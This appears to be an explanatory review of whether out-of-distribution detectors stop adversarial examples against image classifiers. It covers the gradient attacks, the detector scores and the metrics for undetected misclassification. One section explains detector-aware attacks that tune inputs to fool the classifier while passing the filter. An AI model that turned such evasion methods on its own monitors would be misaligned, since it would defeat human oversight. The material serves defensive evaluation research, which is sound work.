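# Does flagging out-of-distribution inputs reduce the misclassification of adversarial examples? The evidence by type of attack

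## Adversarial examples, out-of-distribution detectors and the filter

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "washer" or "sled dog". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of labelled pictures. An attacker can often make such a network return a wrong label by altering a picture, usually too slightly to change what the picture shows. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

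Even without an attacker, classifiers also mislabel pictures of things that are not on their list of labels, because they give every picture a label from that list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to deal with this. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The detector scores how unusual each input looks and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. An operator who uses the detector as a filter rejects flagged inputs before anything acts on the classifier's answer. The system might then ask for another picture or pass the case to a person.

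Researchers hope that the same filter will also stop adversarial examples. This hope goes back to an early explanation of why classifiers fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wrote that classifiers work well on natural data but break down at "points in space that do not have high probability in the data distribution". If adversarial examples lie at such points, a detector of unusual inputs should catch them before they cause errors, but whether they lie there is disputed. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of work on both problems, argue that one defence against both would cost less to run and be easier to maintain than two.

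### Features, logits and probabilities

A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Near the end, the picture $x$ has become a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, its features, written $h(x)$. The last layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one number per label:

$$z(x) = W h(x) + b$$

These numbers are the logits, and the label with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people commonly read as probabilities:

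$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With three labels, logits of 6, 2 and 1 give a top probability of about 0.976, and so do logits of 16, 12 and 11. Softmax therefore discards the overall size of the logits, which some detectors are built to use.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, normally the cross-entropy $J(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, which is small when the correct label $y$ has a high probability. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the picture to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x J$, gives the direction in which to change each pixel value.

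### The attacks and where they end

An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier misclassify $x + \delta$, while keeping the size of $\delta$ within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four brightness levels out of 255. Under the $L_2$ norm, size is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

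Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum, $w \cdot x$, to explain why a change of four brightness levels is enough. If the attacker shifts each of the $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a shift of 4/255 in each moves the sum by about 2,360 times $m$. Random noise of the same size doesn't do this on average, because its contributions tend to cancel.

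Attacks differ in how far past the decision boundary they move an image. The decision boundary is the surface where the two largest logits are equal and the predicted label changes. Just past it, the wrong label's logit is only slightly larger than the next. An attack that continues well beyond it can produce a wrong label with a probability near 1. A detector that uses the logits therefore receives very different inputs in the two cases.

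The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step to raise the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The method changes every pixel value by the full perturbation budget in a single step. It doesn't check whether the predicted label has changed, so the image may fall short of the decision boundary or end up far past it.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and clips the result to the budget each time. In the paper's experiments, each step changed a pixel value by one brightness level, and BIM ran for enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the budget. BIM continues taking steps even after the image crosses the classifier's decision boundary.

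Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop but starts from a random point within the budget, and often from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point that the budget allows. In their study of how the loss behaves they ran PGD until the loss stopped rising, which can be long after the label has changed.

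*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes masked PGD, which confines these steps to a rectangle within the picture. The attacker usually drops the limit on individual pixels. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) points out that a budget of 1 is no restriction when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The result is a visible patch. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses patches of 8 by 8 pixels on the small pictures of the CIFAR datasets and 60 by 60 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Like ordinary PGD, masked PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer is wrong.

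*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, because badly tuned attacks had made many defences look stronger than they were. Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, which can fail when the classifier is very sure of the correct label, because the gradient then rounds to zero. The other uses a loss based on the gap between the correct logit and its rivals, divided by another gap between logits so that their scale doesn't matter. Both versions try to increase their loss as much as possible, not merely to reach the decision boundary. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, so it ends close to the boundary. The fourth is Square, described below. AutoAttack's adversarial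 examples therefore do not all lie similarly close to the boundary.

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that alters the label. At each step it treats the classifier as linear around the current picture, which makes the shortest path to the nearest boundary easy to compute. For two classes separated by the sign of a function $f$, the step is

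$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2^2} \nabla f(x)$$

The attack stops as soon as the label changes. Its steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the total change by 2% to move the picture across it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) also keeps the change small, but it lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary to go. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the attack picks a wrong label $t$ and minimises

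$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The second term stops falling once the wrong label's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the value Carlini and Wagner used in their attacks, the image ends up just across the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ moves it further into the wrong class. Because $\kappa$ affects detection, a report that names the attack without giving $\kappa$ is incomplete.

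Square is a black-box attack, so it needs no gradients and the attacker only sends pictures to the classifier and observes the outputs. The other attacks here are white-box and need the network's internals. Square changes randomly placed square blocks of the picture and keeps a change if it reduces the correct label's lead. Within AutoAttack it has 5,000 tries and stops at the first wrong answer, so the wrong label may have only a narrow lead. But the $L_\infty$ form of the attack places the pixel changes at the edge of the budget from the start, so they are not small.

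An attack can also fail. Kurakin and colleagues warn that none of their methods guarantees that an image will be misclassified, yet they call every output an "adversarial image". In the stricter sense, an image that the classifier still labels correctly is only an attempted adversarial example, and a filter that rejects it has prevented no error.

### The detector scores

The detectors that matter most here are post-hoc: an engineer adds them to a finished classifier without retraining it. Some authors define the score so that high values mean "normal". Lorenz and colleagues, for instance, treat an input as in-distribution when its score is at least a threshold $\tau$. The formulas below run the other way. A higher score $u(x)$ means a more unusual input, and the threshold rule is:

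$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } u(x) > \tau$$

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) computes scores on held-out clean images and sets the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of those scores, so the filter wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. It uses no adversarial images to set the threshold. A stricter threshold flags more adversarial images but also more clean ones, and the right balance has to be determined by measurement.

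The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$u_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) treats an input as unusual when no label has a high probability. Lorenz and colleagues list probabilities and logits as separate sources of scores, but softmax computes probabilities from the logits alone, so MSP belongs with the logit detectors.

The energy score also uses only the logits, though it retains their overall size:

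$$u_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. In the earlier example, logits of 6, 2 and 1 have an energy of about −6.0, while logits of 16, 12 and 11 have an energy of about −16.0. MSP is the same for both inputs, but the energy score marks the first as much more unusual.

ODIN modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a large temperature before applying softmax, which flattens the probabilities, and it first nudges the picture by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes the predicted label more probable:

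$$\tilde{x} = x + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\right), \qquad u_{\mathrm{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

ODIN's perturbation of the input is close to FGSM in reverse. It is meant to raise the top probability more for in-distribution pictures than for others, which widens the gap between them. The gradient passes through the whole network, but the score still comes from the logits.

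The Mahalanobis distance score works on features. From the training data, the engineer computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary together around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$u_{\mathrm{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

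The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary, so a small shift in one of those directions can produce a large score. Lee and colleagues proposed this detector in 2018 for both OOD inputs and adversarial attacks. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes together, which removes the part of the score that isn't specific to any class.

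Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales each feature vector to length 1, giving $\bar{h}(x)$, and measures how far the input is from its $k$-th closest training example:

$$u_{\mathrm{KNN}}(x) = \lVert \bar{h}(x) - \bar{h}_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The price is storage and search time. On ImageNet, as Gursoy and Mansard note, the detector must keep and search 1.28 million feature vectors.

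ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses features and logits together. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM takes the part of $h(x)$ that lies outside those directions, the residual $r(x)$, measured from an origin that the last layer's weights determine, and treats its scaled length as the logit of an extra label meaning "none of these". The score is the softmax probability of that extra label:

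$$u_{\mathrm{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert}}{e^{\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert} + \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit to the typical size of the largest real logit. Rearranging the formula shows that ViM ranks inputs by $\alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$ plus the energy score at $T = 1$, so a picture with a small residual and very large logits will get a score typical of normal inputs.

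Many newer detectors are related to these. MLS uses the largest logit directly, and GEN uses a generalised entropy of the probabilities. ReAct, ASH and SCALE clip, prune or rescale the features, then compute a score from the resulting logits.

### What the attacker is trying to fool

All the attacks listed above target the classifier. In these plain attacks, the attacker raises the classifier's loss and ignores the detector, either because they don't know it exists or because they don't care. If the filter catches the resulting input, it is because the attack also happened to disturb the detector's score.

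An attacker can instead target only the detector, and Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The attacker can lower the score of an OOD picture so that it passes the filter and the classifier gives it a label that cannot be right. The attacker can also raise the score of an ordinary picture so that the filter rejects an input the classifier would have handled correctly. The method is much the same as before, except that the attacker follows the gradient of $u(x)$ rather than the gradient of the loss.

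A detector-aware attack aims at both. It looks for a picture within the budget that the classifier gets wrong and the filter lets through:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u(x') \le \tau$$

In practice, an attacker often maximises a weighted combination, such as $J(x',y) - \lambda u(x')$, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the input is misclassified and its score looks normal. Any such input would also fool the classifier without the filter, so adding the filter can only reduce the attacker's options. The size of the reduction depends on how often a misclassified input can also have a normal-looking score.

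Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference, although their detector finds and blanks out adversarial patches rather than flagging OOD inputs. Their "downstream-only" attack uses gradients from the classifier alone, while their adaptive attack also uses gradients from the patch detector. The detector makes a yes-or-no decision about each pixel, and this hard cut-off has no useful gradient, so the adaptive attack replaces it with a smooth curve when computing gradients. An attacker may not need this substitution against an OOD filter, because the score behind the threshold is usually smooth already.

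Researchers call a detector "adversarially robust" in two senses. Karunanayake and colleagues use "robust OOD detection" for distinguishing in-distribution from OOD inputs even when an attacker has perturbed them to mislead the detector. They use "unified robustness" for methods that handle both OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues use the second sense when they test post-hoc detectors, so they never design their attacks to evade the detector.

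## How to measure whether a filter reduces misclassification

A filter can flag most of the images an attacker has altered and still prevent few errors, because it prevents an error only when it flags an input that the classifier gets wrong. If it flags an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly, the system loses a correct answer.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes OOD detection from out-of-model-scope detection, which means finding inputs that a particular classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps this distinction for systems that find the runway in images taken during landing.

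To measure how much detecting OOD inputs differs from detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector. They combined ordinary test images with 27 sets of unusual ones, including images attacked with FGSM, DeepFool and PGD, then used each image's known source to flag every unusual image and pass every ordinary one. Some errors still got through because classifiers also mislabel ordinary test images. When the unusual images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. It missed a larger share when the unusual images had been attacked. It also rejected correct answers on attacked images that had not fooled the classifier.

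### Four outcomes for an attacked input

Every attacked input falls into one of four cells:

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier is wrong** | $a$: error removed | $b$: undetected error |
| **Classifier is right** | $c$: correct answer lost | $d$: correct answer kept |

With $N = a + b + c + d$ attacked inputs, the undetected misclassification rate is

$$U = \frac{b}{N}$$

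Without a filter, the error rate on the same inputs is $S = (a+b)/N$, so the filter lowers it by $a/N$. The filter also rejects a fraction $c/N$ of the attacked inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The false positive rate measures how often it rejects clean inputs. A study has to report both $U$ and the false positive rate, since a filter that flags everything has a $U$ of zero.

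Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) proposed this measure and called it the "undetected rate" in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. They considered it insufficient to report the share of adversarial examples that a detector catches, as earlier work had done, because failed attacks don't need to be caught. They set their threshold to flag 5% of clean validation images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reported the undetected rate alongside the false positive rate.

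Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, had already defined a similar quantity, the "joint success rate". They report it at the threshold where it equals the share of clean inputs that the filter rejects. That threshold changes with the attack and the detector, so their figures cannot be compared with rates measured at a fixed 5% false positive rate. They also point out that attackers and defenders may count success differently. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit has failed if the classifier outputs "yield", but the defender still has a wrong answer. An undetected rate that counts only the attacker's chosen label can therefore understate how often the defender gets an undetected wrong answer.

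Many studies give only the attack success rate $S$ and the share $D$ of all attacked inputs that the detector flags. These two numbers leave a range for $U$:

$$\max(0,\, S - D) \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min(S,\, 1 - D)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of images and the detector flags 60% of all the images. If it flags exactly the misclassified images, $U$ is zero. If the flagged images include every failed attack, only a third of the successful attacks are flagged, and $U$ is 40%. FGSM had a similar success rate, 59%, against the CIFAR-10 classifier that Lorenz and colleagues tested. When every attack succeeds, $U$ can only be $1 - D$.

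Some studies avoid the problem by scoring only successful attacks. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) keeps an attacked image only if the classifier labels it differently from the original. The detection rate then covers only errors that the attack caused, and multiplying the filter's miss rate by $S$ gives the rate of undetected errors from the attack. Images that the classifier got wrong before the attack need separate treatment, because they count towards $U$ as defined above even though the attack did not cause those errors.

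### Comparison with random rejection

A filter that flags 5% of all inputs at random removes about 5% of the errors. A fall in $U$ is therefore evidence of a useful filter only if the filter flags a larger share of the misclassified inputs than of the correctly classified ones.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures that allow this comparison. For a classifier whose errors all matter equally, "safety gain" is the share of all inputs on which the filter removes an error, "residual hazard" is the share on which an error gets through, and "availability cost" is the share on which the filter rejects a correct answer. On a set of attacked inputs, these are $a/N$, $b/N$ and $c/N$.

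They tried two filters on CIFAR-10 pictures, some with altered brightness. One filter used features from the classifier. The other used features from a separate auto-encoder, a network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. The last two columns below follow from the published figures:

| Filter | Errors removed | Errors left | Correct answers lost | Share of errors flagged | Share of correct answers flagged |
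|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder features | 18.4% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier features | 7.4% | 25.1% | 15.4% | 23% | 23% |

The filter that used the classifier's features removed errors on 7.4% of the inputs, but random rejection would have done as well, because the filter flagged wrong and right answers at the same rate. The auto-encoder filter did somewhat better than random rejection, but it flagged almost half the correct answers.

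A different measure, selective risk, is the error rate among the inputs that the filter passes, or $b/(b+d)$ in the table of four cells. It can rise while the number of undetected errors falls. If a classifier gets 60 of 100 attacked inputs wrong, and the filter flags 30 of the wrong answers and all 40 right ones, undetected errors fall from 60 to 30, but selective risk rises from 60% to 100% because every remaining answer is wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends selective risk for telling a user how far to trust an accepted answer. To judge the whole system, it uses "generalized risk", the probability that an input is both misclassified and accepted, which is $U$ on attacked inputs.

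All of these counts give every error the same weight. Guerin and colleagues object that reading a "stop" sign as "speed limit 30" is worse than confusing two speed limits. A wrong rejection can also be dangerous. In their example of a drone making an emergency landing, a filter that rejects a safe landing zone may leave the drone with no other safe place to land.

### Why AUROC does not give the undetected rate

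Most studies of OOD detectors report AUROC, the chance that a random attacked input scores as more unusual than a random clean one. It equals the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 D(f)\, df$$

Here $D(f)$ is the detection rate at the threshold that flags a share $f$ of clean inputs. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, a 2016 paper, uses AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold, and different operators will want different thresholds. But an operator who can lose at most 5% of clean inputs will never use the thresholds that cover the other 95% of the range AUROC averages over.

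A detector with an AUROC of 90 can therefore catch almost any share of attacked inputs at a 5% false positive rate. It might catch none until it flags more than 5% of clean inputs, then nearly all of them at looser thresholds. Or it might catch almost 95% at the 5% point and hardly any more after that. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) also criticises the usual metrics for taking little account of the threshold.

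Failed attacks cause a further problem if a study includes them among the adversarial inputs. The overall AUROC is then a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = S \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{successful}} + (1 - S) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{failed}}$$

If 60% of attacks succeed, and a detector has an AUROC of 50 (chance level) on those and 90 on the failed attacks, the study would report an AUROC of 66 across all attacks. A reader might then wrongly conclude that the filter removes errors better than chance. The combined score can also understate how well a detector catches successful attacks, because failed attacks that look normal lower it.

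Some researchers use AUROC to measure how well a filter separates wrong answers from right ones, instead of attacked inputs from clean ones. This fits the purpose of the filter better, but Traub and colleagues note that it doesn't account for how often the classifier is wrong. Two systems can have the same AUROC even if one lets through ten times as many errors.

### What an AUROC far below 50 means

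A filter with an AUROC of 50 does no better than guessing. At 10, a random attacked input scores as *less* unusual than a random clean one in 90% of pairs, ignoring ties. Lowering the threshold to flag more inputs then mostly rejects clean inputs before it catches the attacked ones.

At very low values, AUROC does put a useful limit on the detection rate. Loosening the threshold never makes the flagged share fall, so whatever the filter catches at a 5% false positive rate it also catches at every higher rate. This gives

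$$D(0.05) \le \frac{\text{AUROC}}{0.95}$$

with AUROC written as a fraction. If AUROC is 1 on the percentage scale, the filter catches at most about 1.05% of attacked inputs while it rejects 5% of clean ones. Random rejection would remove nearly five times as many attacked inputs. Values this low are not hypothetical, as Lorenz and colleagues found AUROCs below 1 for several detectors under PGD.

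Because the score is wrong this consistently, an operator could catch these attacks by flagging unusually low scores. But a filter that flagged only low scores would let through the odd-looking inputs that OOD detectors are meant to reject. Flagging both extremes avoids this, but uses some of the allowed false positives to guard against attacks that may never come.

### Two meanings of "FPR95"

The other common metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as "positive" in a given study.

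Lorenz and colleagues describe FPR95 as the share of samples that the detector falsely recognises as in-distribution. On this reading, the threshold keeps 95% of clean inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD or attacked inputs that pass. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, defines the metric the same way.

Gursoy and Mansard treat OOD inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that the filter catches 95% of attacked inputs, and FPR95 is the share of clean inputs it flags at that threshold. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) also measures false alarms on clean inputs, but at a detection rate of 90%.

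The difference between the two conventions is easy to miss because low values are good under both, and a detector that guesses scores 95 under both. For other detectors, the two values can be very different. Suppose 90% of attacked images score above every clean image, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as clean images. When the filter flags 5% of clean images, 9.5% of attacked images pass, so FPR95 is 9.5 under the first convention. To catch 95% of attacked images, the filter must flag half of that other 10%, which means also flagging half of all clean images, so FPR95 is 50 under the second convention.

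Only the first version gives the miss rate at a 5% false positive rate, and that miss rate equals $U$ if every attack succeeded. The second measures how many clean inputs the operator must reject to catch nearly all the attacks. Setting its threshold requires examples of the attack, which an operator may not have. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that this threshold generally differs from one fixed on clean data.

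The FPR95 values in Lorenz and colleagues' paper may not follow the paper's own description. They built their tests on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for OOD detectors, and according to Gursoy and Mansard, its evaluation code treats OOD inputs as positive. One therefore can't safely convert the FPR95 values into detection rates. AUROC doesn't have this ambiguity, because it stays the same if one swaps the positive class and reverses the score.

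### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detection rate can go with a large number of false alarms when attacks are rare. Take an invented case of 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are successful attacks and 9,900 are clean. For simplicity, the classifier labels every clean input correctly. The filter has a 5% false positive rate, so it rejects 495 clean inputs whatever it does with the attacks. The table compares two detection rates, with random rejection for reference:

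| Detection rate | Errors removed | Errors left | Clean inputs lost | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 84 | 16 | 495 | 84 of 579, or 14.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 495 | 10 of 505, or 2.0% |
| 5% (random) | 5 | 95 | 495 | 5 of 500, or 1.0% |

At a detection rate of 84%, the system loses about six correct answers for each error it removes. That may be a good trade if rejecting an input only means taking another picture and an error could injure someone. At a detection rate of 10%, the system loses almost 50 correct answers for each error it removes, and the filter catches only five more attacks than random rejection would.

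The share of flags that are right, known as precision, depends heavily on how common attacks are. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are successful attacks and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a test set that is half clean and half attacked, like the one in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, the filter that catches 84% of attacks would have a precision of 94%. The filter that catches only 10% would still have a precision of 67%.

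The threshold can be set to reject fewer clean inputs. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) sets it to reject at most 1% of the clean inputs that the system classifies correctly. In the invented case, that would reduce the number of these inputs rejected from 495 to 99, but the filter would usually catch fewer attacks as well. Qin and colleagues observe that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is, which an operator will rarely know in advance.

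## Theory: whether adversarial examples are out of distribution, and what rejection can guarantee

An OOD filter stops an adversarial example only if the change that fools the classifier also makes the picture look unusual. Researchers disagree about whether it usually does, partly because they define "out of distribution" differently. Theoretical results on what any rejection rule could guarantee, however good its score, are also mixed. One theorem suggests that rejection helps little against a determined attacker, while another guarantees few errors on any test inputs.

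### Evidence that attacks leave the distribution

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gave early evidence that adversarial examples are out of distribution. Its statistical test compares a set of inputs with the original data, and it needed only 10 to 100 inputs to flag sets containing adversarial examples with confidence. But a filter that judges one picture at a time may miss a slight shift that is detectable across many pictures, because the ordinary variation between pictures can hide it.

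Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested single pictures. They trained PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable a picture is, on clean pictures from CIFAR-10. PixelCNN goes through a picture in reading order, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplies the results:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W attacks, with a budget of 8/255, targeted a classifier that labelled 92% of clean test pictures correctly. PixelCNN typically gave the attacked pictures a probability several orders of magnitude lower than it gave clean ones, although it was trained without using the attacks or the classifier.

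To turn this into a detector, Song and colleagues ranked each new picture against the $N$ training pictures. If $T$ of them are no more probable than the new picture, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

and a small value marks the picture as unusual. Clean test pictures had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. Attacked pictures did not, and the difference was clearest for FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes than DeepFool and C&W.

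In the same experiment, random noise of the same size also pushed pictures out of the training distribution. The classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy pictures correctly, compared with 15% after FGSM and none after BIM. Low probability is therefore not enough to cause an error, and a filter that rejects low-probability pictures would reject many noisy ones that the classifier labels correctly.

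PixelCNN also easily detects changes that make a picture less probable, but not changes that make it more probable. Song and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit this, because the model and the classifier have separate weights. They also built a defence that uses PixelCNN to move each picture towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that cut the accuracy of this defence to 9% at about the same budget. The attack targeted the repair step and not the p-value test, but it weakens the argument that an attacker would struggle to fool the model and the classifier together.

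### Leaving the manifold

One geometric argument that adversarial examples are out of distribution is that natural pictures lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pictures. For example, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, but a printed letter depends on its font, position, size, slant and rotation. Most directions lead off the manifold, so an attacker who may change any pixel will usually leave it.

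Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, checked this on pictures whose manifold they knew. They generated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them with a known function. After attacking a classifier with PGD, they searched for the point $\pi(\tilde{x})$ on the manifold closest to each adversarial example $\tilde{x}$. This was almost always the original picture, which gives

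$$\lVert \tilde{x} - \pi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2 \approx \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2$$

So the attack had moved the picture almost at right angles to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold around each picture from its 50 nearest neighbours.

This is good evidence for small greyscale images of characters, but nobody knows the true manifold of photographs. Some background pixels in the character images never vary, so changing just one of them gives the image zero probability. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.3 of the full brightness range, or about 19 times 4/255.

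An adversarial image that lies off the data manifold may still pass an OOD filter. Most of the detectors described earlier rely on the network that the attacker has fooled, and that network's features and logits can look normal even when the pixels do not.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, still describes adversarial inputs as inherently following a different distribution from clean ones.

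### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also showed that an attacker can fool a classifier without leaving the manifold. Their second attack leaves the pixels alone and changes the latent code $z$, the short list of numbers from which a decoder produces the picture:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; J(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \zeta \rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

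With the known decoder, every output is a possible letter. Other kinds of pictures came from trained decoders, so they were only as realistic as those decoders allowed. The resulting changes look like natural variation. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover.

This kind of change could turn the picture into a real member of another class, and the classifier should then change its label. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label remains the most probable one under the true distribution. They tried to ensure this by training a separate decoder for each class.

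They found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to produce than ordinary ones. The attack's success rate fell along with the ordinary test error as they increased the training set from 250 pictures to 40,000. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are errors the classifier would make on natural data, which the attacker has deliberately searched for. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore not flag them, just as the simulated perfect detector of Guérin and colleagues let through the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images.

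On-manifold attacks usually change the pixels more than ordinary attacks do. They therefore limit what an OOD filter can achieve against an attacker who can make these larger changes, but they don't show that small-budget attacks such as PGD stay in distribution.

### A definition based on meaning

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) treat an adversarial example as in-distribution by definition if the original image was. They write $\Omega(x)$ for the set of changes that preserve the meaning of an image $x$, and for any $\delta$ in that set they give $x$ and $x + \delta$ the same membership. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a stop sign, so it remains in-distribution if the original was.

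By this definition, every adversarial example made by slightly perturbing an ordinary test picture is in-distribution, so flagging it is an error. The definition suits the attacks that Chen and colleagues mainly study, which make a detector reject legitimate inputs or accept out-of-distribution ones. It suits a filter against misclassification less well, because if the classifier labels the altered stop sign a speed limit, the operator wants the picture rejected even if it is in-distribution.

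The definition is also consistent with what Song and colleagues measured, because a picture can keep its meaning and still have pixel values that almost never occur together in natural pictures. Whether a filter flags such a picture depends on the detector's score.

### The test at 1/255

Chen and colleagues supported their view with an experiment in which they attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255. They then measured how many attacked pictures each detector flagged at a 5% false positive rate.

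Some detectors need a retrained classifier. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give nearly equal probabilities to all labels on a separate set of unrelated pictures. Adversarial training trains the classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels.

| Detector | Attacked CIFAR-10 pictures flagged | Attacked CIFAR-100 pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 10.75% | 0.06% |
| ODIN | 4.02% | 0.74% |
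| Mahalanobis distance | 7.13% | 4.29% |
| Outlier exposure | 12.22% | 4.36% |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 12.95% | 5.21% |
| Adversarial training | 7.69% | 3.14% |

ALOE, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose against attacks on the detector, did not change the picture much, at 8.85% and 7.32%.

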